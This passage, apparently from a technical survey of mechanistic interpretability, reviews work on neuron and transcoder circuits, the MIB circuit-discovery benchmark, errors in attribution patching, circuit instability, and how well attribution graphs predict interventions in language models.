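A threshold on activation keeps A and B and loses nearly all of the preference for "are". Ranking by attribution puts C first, and C alone keeps nearly all of that preference. But C would be a poor summary of the layer's full output to the residual stream, because that output also has to serve other predictions. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well a few units could stand in for the MLPs in general, whereas Arora and colleagues tested how few units are enough to determine one contrast when the rest are held at their averages. Arora and colleagues note that the earlier study did not run the most informative comparison, which would keep the gradient-based tracing and replace the transcoder features with neurons.

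Shabalin and Piotrowski followed up on the general test, first reproducing the earlier result on Gemma 3 4B. When they kept only an MLP layer's most active neurons, the layer approximated its normal output less accurately than a constant average would have. They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original predictions than with transcoders, and the pattern held on other models. The reconstruction error was still much higher than with transcoders.

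They conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, since the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, while a standard transcoder is trained only to reconstruct the MLP's output. A transcoder with the same extra training might match the neurons. Unlike the original neurons, the corrected ones require training, although one linear map is much simpler than a transcoder.

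### Transcoder features that match a neuron

The transcoder features that Shabalin and Piotrowski matched to single neurons also appear in attribution graphs. They call these neuron features, and define them as features whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes for all but one of the transcoders they tested. In early layers, they made up a third of the nodes or less.

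A feature that corresponds to something in the model should reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start. In a million-feature transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 features did. The layer itself has 20,480 units if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, and about half of the recurring features were neuron features. Most of the features gained by making the transcoder wider were therefore unstable.

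Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested arithmetic. They found transcoder features that match the addition neurons Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-3.1-8B, and ablating these features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Ablating less closely matched features that wrote to the same part of the residual stream had no strong effect. In this model, at least, transcoder features and neurons give much the same account of how the model adds.

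Transcoders still had advantages over neurons. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers found the transcoder unit and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then checked the text on which each was most active. The transcoder unit responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron almost never did. Transcoder features also stayed coherent over a wider range of activations, whereas neurons were comparably clear only when strongly active. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each also respond to other things, while the transcoder had cleaner features that combined two to four neurons.

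A cleaner feature isn't necessarily one the model uses, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain whether the original model represents concepts like these. Their main results concern per-layer transcoders, so those results don't establish how faithful cross-layer transcoders are.

### An agreement circuit with 18 neurons

The smallest neuron circuit so far comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, which studied prompts such as "The key to the cabinet" in Pythia-1B. The circuit has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head that carries the subject's grammatical number to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons that turn it into a preference for "is" or "are". The researchers used RelP to find candidates, added a few neurons by hand based on a different method, and then removed those that made no difference.

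Ablating this circuit cut the model's average preference for the right verb, measured in log probability, from 3.48 to 0.76, a drop of 78%. A second test replaced only the circuit's activations with those from the sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, which moved the preference to −2.29. Changing the subject would have moved it to −3.48, so the circuit accounted for 83% of the shift. The circuit did nearly as well on sentences from Wikipedia, with 73% and 82% on the two tests, but failed on sentences with an added adverb.

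This circuit isn't the whole mechanism. The researchers left out the first MLP layer because ablating it damages the model in general, and they found that a second attention head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. Their second test is easier to pass than a faithfulness test because everything outside the circuit keeps working normally. That makes the result hard to compare with the 200 neurons in Llama, which were tested with all other neurons set to their averages.

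### How sparse are neurons in general?

Neurons have a reputation for being hard to interpret partly because researchers described them by the text that activates them. In the first part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap instead look at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" on two unrelated inputs, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention the name.

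Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which helps anyone tracing a circuit through several layers. Facts were more spread out, and the model usually got a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

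Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons are precise enough to make predictions. They had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP units, called experts, on each token. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts also raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

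That percentage still leaves a large graph. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger, but the number needed rises into the hundreds of thousands per token.

These counts are compatible with circuits of 200 or even 18 neurons. Predicting the next token depends on grammar, topic, style and all the other information the model has about the text. An agreement test holds almost all of that constant and measures only the choice between "is" and "are". Without such a contrast, explaining a whole prediction may involve far more neurons than anyone can label.

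## How well do patching and mask circuits hold up under tests?

For years, researchers compared circuit-discovery methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing, so a method could lead in one study and trail in the next. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track uses four kinds of task:

- indirect object identification (IOI);
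- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt;
- multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level, in an easy and a harder set.

The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5B), Gemma-2 (2B) and Llama-3.1 (8B). It scores a model only on tasks the model does well, so GPT-2 small appears only on IOI. Every prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, so all methods use the same contrast. Final scores come from a private test set, which for IOI includes names and objects that don't appear in the public prompts.

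### Faithfulness over all circuit sizes

MIB measures faithfulness with the ratio from Marks and colleagues, using the logit difference and giving everything outside the circuit its corrupted value. A single circuit's score depends heavily on its size, so each method has to supply circuits at a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two scores are

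CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Suppose a method's faithfulness is 0.5 over half the range and 1.5 over the other half. Its CPR is 1, the same as if it had matched the model at every size, but its CMD is 0.5. CPR rewards circuits that leave out the parts working against the right answer. CMD is therefore the better guide to whether a circuit behaves like the model.

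Both scores depend mostly on large circuits, since sizes between 50% and 100% of the edges take up half the range. A method whose circuits did nothing until they included the whole model would have a CMD of 0.75, about the same as random circuits. If the circuits instead did nothing at 5% of the edges but were perfect from 10% upwards, the CMD would be only about 0.07. Many published circuits contain far fewer than 5% of the edges, so a low CMD is weak evidence that a method finds good circuits of the size people try to read.

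### The scores

The table covers the three model and task pairs on which all the methods could run. On larger models, exact patching takes too long and the learned mask, uniform gradient sampling, needs too much memory. The last column comes from a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance. The scores in that column show how well each method separates the circuit's edges from the model's other edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

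| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching of every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
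| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues judged EAP-IG the best method on average across all models and both scores. It did worst on the harder science questions, where its CMD on Llama-3.1 was 0.22, compared with 0.18 for plain EAP.

Activation patching gave surprisingly mixed results, given that EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. It came first on GPT-2 small but did badly on Qwen-2.5 and fell below chance on the known circuit. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the poor results. It also measures each edge's effect exactly but separately, and those effects may not predict what happens when thousands of edges change together. However, the learned mask does consider edges together, and it didn't perform best either.

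### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition based on MIB. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, most of which refined EAP-IG.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Edge Pruning masks that started from EAP-IG's scores, then averaged the result with the scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. On the private test set, this combination raised the average CPR from EAP-IG's 1.59 to 1.83, but the average CMD was 0.03 for both. Its circuits therefore favoured the right answer more strongly but matched the model no more closely. On GPT-2 small, the combination's CPR was 2.43, so by this measure its circuits did more than twice as well as the model.

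A second team found that some edges had a positive EAP-IG score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another. They discarded those edges and got some of the best CMD scores in the competition, but did worse than ordinary EAP-IG on multiple choice with Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Their method matched the best entries on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but its CMD on the same task in Qwen-2.5 was 0.57.

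Arora and colleagues later tested relevance patching (RelP) on the benchmark's five Llama-3.1 tasks, where it had the best CMD on three and the second-best on the other two. These circuits consist of whole heads and MLP blocks, so the result doesn't depend on the neurons the team used elsewhere.

MIB compares patching and mask methods with one another but not with circuit tracing, because neither its original methods nor the shared-task entries include a transcoder-based attribution graph. One obstacle is that an entry must rank the connections between a model's own parts for a whole task, whereas an attribution graph connects features on a single prompt. Information flow routes is also a linear attribution method, but it scores an edge by the similarity of two vectors and uses no transcoders, so its poor results are weak evidence about circuit tracing.

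MIB's second track tests learned features, but not in circuits. It measures how well a method can find a given concept, such as the carried digit in a sum, inside an activation. Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders did no better on this track than the ordinary entries of the activation vector. The best method learned its directions from labelled examples of the concept.

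### Where the gradient estimate fails

EAP and its relatives assume that an effect grows in proportion to the size of the patch. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out how wrong this is for a single component. If patching changes an activation by δ, the true effect is

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Suppose the metric is x² and a patch moves x from 1 to 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, but the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The second term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which makes up the whole difference.

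Computing the second term takes one extra backward pass because it requires only the product of H and δ, not the full matrix. Zhang and Wang also divide the second term by the first to get a reliability score. In the example, the score is 4 / 4 = 1, which means the error may be as large as the estimate.

Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network rather than the component being patched. In three models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the activation function's curvature made the estimates worse.

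A single correction can overshoot for large patches, so the researchers also split the patch into several smaller steps and corrected each step. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
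| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |

The correction worked very well on IOI in two of the models but hardly at all on factual recall, where the corrupted prompt replaces a word with a random one. On Pythia-410M, a single correction doubled the error. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, were about as accurate as the five-step version on most of the smaller models.

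Such errors can drop an important head from a circuit. In GPT-2 small, a head that marks repeated names in the IOI task ranks 7th by effect under real patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads would leave it out. The correction moved it up to 12th, and the reliability score had flagged its estimate as suspect. On Pythia-410M, the score's recommended threshold caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates, but only about a third of the estimates it flagged were that wrong.

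Zhang and Wang tested GIM's accuracy on individual heads across 13 model and task pairs, and it did worse than uncorrected attribution patching on 12 of them. They don't consider this a refutation of GIM, because it is designed to find circuits that score well when many edges change at once.

### Scores built for one kind of ablation

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of ablating single connections in a small network that models a fruit fly's motion vision. The network is not a language model, but it has only 604 adjustable connections between cell types, so Dhawan could ablate every one and record the true effect. The ablations replaced a connection's signal with zero, an average from other stimuli, or its value during a different stimulus.

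EAP scores calculated for zero ablation predicted its effects well, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, but their correlation with the effects of average replacement was only 0.13. Scores calculated for average replacement had a correlation of 0.87 with those effects. The mismatch mattered much less for identifying the 20 most important connections, where the area under the ROC curve was 0.93 with the mismatched scores and 0.97 with the matched ones. So scores calculated for one ablation can still give a useful shortlist for another, but they don't reliably predict the sizes of its effects.

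Dhawan also kept the top-ranked connections and set the rest to zero. Even when the ranking used the true effects, the network needed a median of 320 of its 604 connections to reproduce its normal responses. This supports one explanation for activation patching's uneven results on MIB, which is that even a perfect measure of each connection's individual effect doesn't show which connections work together.

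### Different circuits, same behaviour

A method can score well on average and still return a different circuit each time it is run. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 variance analysis of EAP-IG by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet for the finding that its results are unstable when the prompts or settings change. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues ran EAP-IG 30 times on IOI in GPT-2 small, each time with a different sample of 100 prompts and a fixed size of 963 edges. They got 30 different circuits, which on new prompts gave the full model's answer 98% of the time on average.

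*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether the differences matter, using a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a random sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three samples per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

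In the largest model, most of the variation that made the circuits look specialised came from rerunning the search. Two circuits from different bands shared an average of 37% of their combined edges, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same band. Circuits from one sample worked as well on another sample from the same band, with accuracy between 99% and 102% of the original.

Edges that ACDC found for only one band were also not specific to that band in their effect. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on the band itself. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

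A test may find no difference because it is insensitive, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two rules that they knew used different parts of the model. Depending on a cue, the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from memory. The same tests detected the difference in which parts the two rules used.

The study also measured how much a lenient evaluation can inflate a circuit's accuracy. In the largest model, the edges common to every condition were only about 12% accurate by themselves. When the researchers kept all the outgoing edges of the same components, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points.

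EAP-IG was the best method on MIB, but here its circuits solved only 2–15% of the copying prompts in the four larger models, compared with 88–96% for ACDC circuits with the same number of edges. It needed two to five times that many edges to reach half of the model's accuracy. Unlike MIB, this test requires the right word out of the whole vocabulary, and the EAP-IG circuits here consisted of the top-ranked edges, which may not connect. The circuits were also small, at 3–12% of the model, and MIB gives that range little weight.

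### One circuit, several mechanisms

A search can also make the opposite error and merge two mechanisms into one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) produced this error deliberately by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists boxes and their contents, then asks, for example, what is in box D. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

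| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit is as faithful as either one. Nearly all of its edges are also in the single-task circuits, with 28% in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who didn't know about the mixture could not have detected it from the faithfulness score.

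Ordinary datasets may contain such mixtures too. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. One variant, for example, used three people instead of two in an IOI sentence. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on the first item and 0.27 on the eighth.

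These results fit with those from the copying task, where the deciding evidence was also whether circuits transfer. Circuits that share few edges can be interchangeable, and the overlap between variants that failed to transfer in one direction (0.55) was about the same as between variants that transferred in both (0.54). Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by attribution scores before looking for circuits, then testing whether the groups' circuits transfer.

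Results also vary with the choice of corrupted prompt. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this choice by looking for directions that the model's gradients share across paraphrases of the same prompt. On twelve tasks in two small models, their rankings were about as good as or better than those of EAP and EAP-IG.

### Two methods, two circuits

Li and Subramani checked whether a circuit stays the same from one example to the next. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples on six tasks in five models, keeping the top 10% of units. They measured what share of each circuit's units appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for circuits of heads and MLP blocks and 3.9% for circuits of neurons.

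The stability of the larger units is less impressive than it looks, because their circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. EAP-IG selects mostly MLP blocks, which made up more than 90% of its circuits in the two Gemma-2 models, and many tasks rely on the same blocks. RelP's circuits were somewhat more specific. Ablating a task's own RelP circuit lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's, compared with a difference of 0.7 points for EAP-IG.

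EAP-IG and RelP also find different circuits. For the same model and task, their circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, even though both methods do well on MIB.

Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of learned features are not both consistent and specific either.

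### Marking one's own homework

EAP estimates the effect of replacing normal values with corrupted ones, and MIB tests EAP's circuits by making that replacement. Critics can object that a good score shows only that the method predicts its own kind of test. Testing on new prompts prevents a method from fitting particular sentences, but it doesn't answer this objection.

MIB's results show that a method's score can depend on how closely its ablation matches the test's. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used corrupted values and 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the first version resembles the test more closely. On the model with a known circuit, where the correct edges don't depend on an ablation, averages did better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 for corrupted values. That difference is small and comes from a single model, but it means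 that the large gap in CMD can't be taken as evidence that corrupted values are much better for finding the right edges.

An ablation can also let a circuit pass even when it cannot be the mechanism. In the fly network, Dhawan replaced signals with their averages over the same stimulus the network was watching. Those averages already carried information about the response, so a search found tiny circuits, with a median of 4.5 connections, that reproduced it in 16 of 20 cases. Only 3 of those circuits contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output.

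Geng and colleagues looked for milder versions of this failure in language models. They took pairs of circuits with the same size, task and discovery method, and measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts (or, for Greater-Than, a valid answer). They then checked how often the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score. The table shows these rates on IOI, Greater-Than and two other tasks in pretrained models, for each type of signal used to replace those outside the circuit when calculating faithfulness.

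| Method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Learned mask | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The first column is less alarming than it seems. The preferred circuit was worse by only one or two percentage points on average, and each point is just one of the 100 test prompts. Zero ablation led to larger mistakes, with an average loss of almost 12 points for learned masks. The objection also still partly applies to this comparison, because Geng and colleagues measured the circuits' answers while replacing values in the rest of the model with values from other prompts.

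They attribute the wrong choices to the altered surroundings in which each circuit runs. A circuit may depend on signals from outside it, so its score partly depends on how well it works with their replacements. To test this, they took 100 wrong choices that persisted on new prompts and restored the normal values of some excluded connections. In 96 cases, they found a set of connections that, when restored, gave the better circuit the better score. They tried up to 50 sets per case, so 96% isn't the success rate of a typical set, but each successful set also had to work on prompts that the search hadn't used.

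### Models with a known circuit

The most direct answer to the circularity objection is to test searches on models whose circuits are known. Researchers either compile a program into a transformer's weights or train a transformer to carry out a specified computation in specified components. They can then check whether a search classified each edge correctly, whatever its faithfulness score. InterpBench is a collection of models trained in the second way, and it inspired the known-circuit model in MIB.

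Geng and colleagues tested the faithfulness score on ten InterpBench tasks. They swapped some of the known circuit's parts for others and checked whether the original still scored higher. When they ablated with values from other prompts, the altered circuit wrongly scored higher in at most 9.3% of comparisons on any task. With zero ablation, the rate reached 77% on one task. On another, where it was 72%, the altered circuits that outscored the original gave the right answer 61 percentage points less often on average. These results favour the kind of ablation that EAP, ACDC and MIB normally use, and they are strong evidence against using zero ablation to choose between circuits of heads and MLP blocks.

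However, models with known circuits are easier to analyse than pretrained ones. EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the full model at least 99.7% of the time on average on each of the ten tasks, and wrong choices between discovered circuits were about half as common as in pretrained models. A model trained to keep a computation in a few assigned places may have little of the redundancy that makes circuits hard to identify in GPT-2 small. There are also few such models, though *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight model and task pairs to InterpBench and uses the collection to train a neural network that predicts circuits in pairs it hasn't seen.

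## How well do attribution graphs predict interventions?

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, so researchers have to check it against the model itself. They change some features' activations in the original model and compare the result with the graph's predictions. For example, Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas features for California ones. The predictions are fairly accurate close to the change and get worse in later layers. Some predictions also hold almost regardless of how the model works, so a successful intervention can be weaker evidence than it seems.

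### Testing many features at once

Changing a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature in the original model is awkward because the feature writes to several layers. Suppose it writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the activity in layer 2 may cause the activity in layer 3, so subtracting the feature's output at both layers during a run could count its effect twice.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold the outputs at those values, and let the MLPs after that range run normally. Attention patterns keep their original values throughout.

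One experiment used constrained patching to check influence, the score used to choose which nodes to keep when pruning. It ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the change in the model's output with KL divergence. Influence predicted the size of this change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation. This supports pruning by influence rather than keeping the most active features.

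To test pairs of features, they again ablated every feature on 20 prompts, this time recording how much each later feature's activation changed relative to its original value. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

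A Spearman correlation compares only rankings. If three pairs had influences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and the ablations changed the targets by 4%, 2% and 1%, the correlation would be 1. Influence also has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of each effect. The correlation of 0.72 therefore shows that the graphs were fairly good at identifying which features affect which others, but not that they predicted the size or direction of those effects.

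A more demanding test compared the full residual stream in the local replacement model and the original model. The researchers made the same change in both, then measured how the activations shifted in each later layer. Each change altered a feature, or pushed the stream in a random direction or along a feature's encoder vector. One layer later, the shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

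The replacement model and the original model diverged over further layers. The direction of the shift became gradually less accurate, while its size could be very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is the cause. When the residual stream grows, the original model divides by a larger number, but the replacement model keeps dividing by the old one.

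Adding features to the transcoder reduced reconstruction error but made the match in direction slightly worse. Per-layer transcoders matched the direction about as well as CLTs. They had smaller errors than CLTs one layer after the change, but at the largest transcoder size their errors built up slightly faster.

### Why direct effects are easy to confirm

In the earlier example, feature F has an activation of 5 and a decoder vector of (2, 1), feature G has an encoder vector of (0.3, 0.2), and the edge from F to G has a weight of 4. Ablating F removes 5 × (2, 1) = (10, 5) from the residual stream, so G's pre-activation falls by 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 4, as the graph predicts.

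We learn very little about the original model from this result, because the prediction would hold even if F and G corresponded to nothing the model uses. Both vectors belong to the transcoder, and the model only carries the change from one to the other along a fixed path.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that freezing attention makes such confirmations almost inevitable, and that they are guaranteed when the patched range reaches the target's layer. Indirect effects are the real test, because if G in turn activates a third feature, that effect depends on how the model's own MLPs respond to the altered residual stream, which may differ from how the transcoder responds.

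The 0.72 correlation includes both easy and hard predictions. Each ablation covered a feature's own layer and the next two, so the effect was almost guaranteed for some nearby pairs of features. A separate correlation for knock-on effects would be more informative.

Some case studies test whether suppressing some features affects others downstream. In the acronym graph, features for "Digital" and "Analytics" both lead to features for saying "DA". Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the features for saying "DA".

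A graph can also predict that an intervention will leave something unchanged. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group strongly affected the answer "basketball" but affected the other group less, which supports the view that the paths are parallel. The addition interventions gave similar evidence.

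### How hard to push, and where

In many of these experiments, the researchers did more than switch features off. They multiplied their activations by −1, or by a larger negative number. If a feature contributes 2 to a logit and its effect is linear, the choice of multiplier matters a lot:

| Activation multiplied by | New contribution | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | 0 | −2 |
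| −1 | −2 | −4 |
| −5 | −10 | −12 |

In the acronym example, multiplying the "say _A" group by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often needed negative multipliers to change a prediction meaningfully. They suspect that their features play the expected roles but capture only part of each mechanism. This is plausible, because a model with several sources of support for an answer may keep that answer after losing one.

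But an effect at −5 doesn't show that the feature matters much at its normal strength. Intervening at −5 may also put the model into a state that ordinary text never produces, where its behaviour is a poor guide to how it usually works.

The researchers also tried different layer ranges and typically used the one with the largest effect. The best of many attempts tends to look better than a typical one, even if the differences are noise. A fairer test would fix the range and strength in advance, or run the same search on unrelated features for comparison.

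The graph can help to choose the range of layers to patch. Constrained patching stops features inside the range from responding to the intervention. The "Analytics" features, for instance, act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing them to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended over those later features. A prediction about this whole pattern is less likely to hold by chance than a prediction that some range will work.

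### The right output from the wrong steps

A transcoder can match a model's output on every input and still misrepresent how the model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a tiny network whose steps the researchers set by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Here are its calculations for the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1:

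| Layer | Unit | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | e | ReLU(a − b − 1) | 1 |
| First | f | ReLU(b − a − 1) | 0 |
| First | g | ReLU(c − d − 1) | 0 |
| First | h | ReLU(d − c − 1) | 1 |
| Second | i | ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1) | 1 |

The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. The output i is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers then trained both kinds of transcoder on this network. A per-layer transcoder can write only to its own layer, so it needed a second-layer feature that read the first layer's results and produced i. The CLT used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features detected combinations of inputs and wrote the outputs of both layers directly.

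A single feature can do this. For example, ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) is 1 for the input in the table and 0 for the other 15. Four such features cover every case where the answer is yes.

The CLT reproduced the network's output perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it misrepresents the steps in between. Setting e to zero in the original network makes i equal ReLU(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, whereas i does not depend on e in the CLT. When the researchers blocked the second layer from using the first layer's results, the original network could no longer produce the answer, which confirms that it needs the step the CLT omits.

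A researcher could easily miss this error when ablating the CLT's own features. If they remove the output of the feature above from both layers, the answer i falls to 0 because the intervention subtracts it directly. If they remove only the first-layer output, e and h fall to 0, so the original network computes i = 0. Either result seems to confirm the CLT's direct edge from the feature to the answer.

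Strictly, the CLT predicts that i should remain after the second intervention, since the feature still writes to the second layer. But a researcher who checks only whether suppressing the feature lowers the answer will miss the mismatch. The risk is higher when researchers choose the layer range by the size of its effect.

A shortcut needs unusually few features in the toy network. Two pairs need four combination features, but ten pairs would need 1,024. A real model's computation may often be too complicated to replace with a lookup table, and a CLT would then have to represent more of the steps.

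### Why sparsity rewards the shortcut

Training a CLT with the usual penalty encourages this kind of shortcut. The penalty depends on each feature's activation and on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If one feature writes to two layers with a strength of 1 each, that length is √2, or about 1.41, whereas two features that write to one layer each have a total length of 2. For ten layers, the lengths are about 3.16 and 10.

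The version of the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used favours shared features even more. It applies the tanh function, which levels off at 1, to each feature's length times its activation, so giving a strongly active feature another decoder barely increases the penalty. A TopK transcoder limits only the number of active features, so the extra decoder adds no penalty.

The rest of the training objective rewards accurate MLP outputs but not preserving the underlying model's intermediate steps, so a CLT can lower its penalty by skipping a step if it can still reproduce the outputs. Penalising the length of each decoder separately might prevent this, but the researchers had not yet tested it.

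### When two graphs of one model disagree

In a real language model, nobody knows the correct steps in advance. Researchers can compare per-layer and cross-layer graphs of the same prompt, but if the graphs disagree, they can't tell from the comparison alone which one is right.

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", paths in the CLT graph average 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 in the other graph. The shorter paths are partly a real advantage, because missing one feature in a long chain can stop a researcher from tracing the path further back.

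But the CLT graph also hides the mutual reinforcement of Copenhagen and Denmark features, which the original model may use. To help determine whether it does, researchers could suppress the Denmark signal in a middle layer and check whether the Copenhagen signal weakens in later layers.

The toy-network study also looked for signs of shortcuts in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number of active features in each layer. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's attribution to the top output token came from features in the first two layers, whereas per-layer transcoder features contributed fairly evenly at all depths.

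These patterns fit the shortcut explanation, but a faithful CLT would also rely more on early layers, because it is supposed to record a repeated signal once, at the layer where the signal first appears.

A case study of memorised text gives more specific evidence. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma-2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, two groups of features produce this answer, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs in a list. This suggests the model combines general grammar with some memorisation. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the present-tense group and connects the answer mostly to features in the first two layers, which looks more like pure memorisation.

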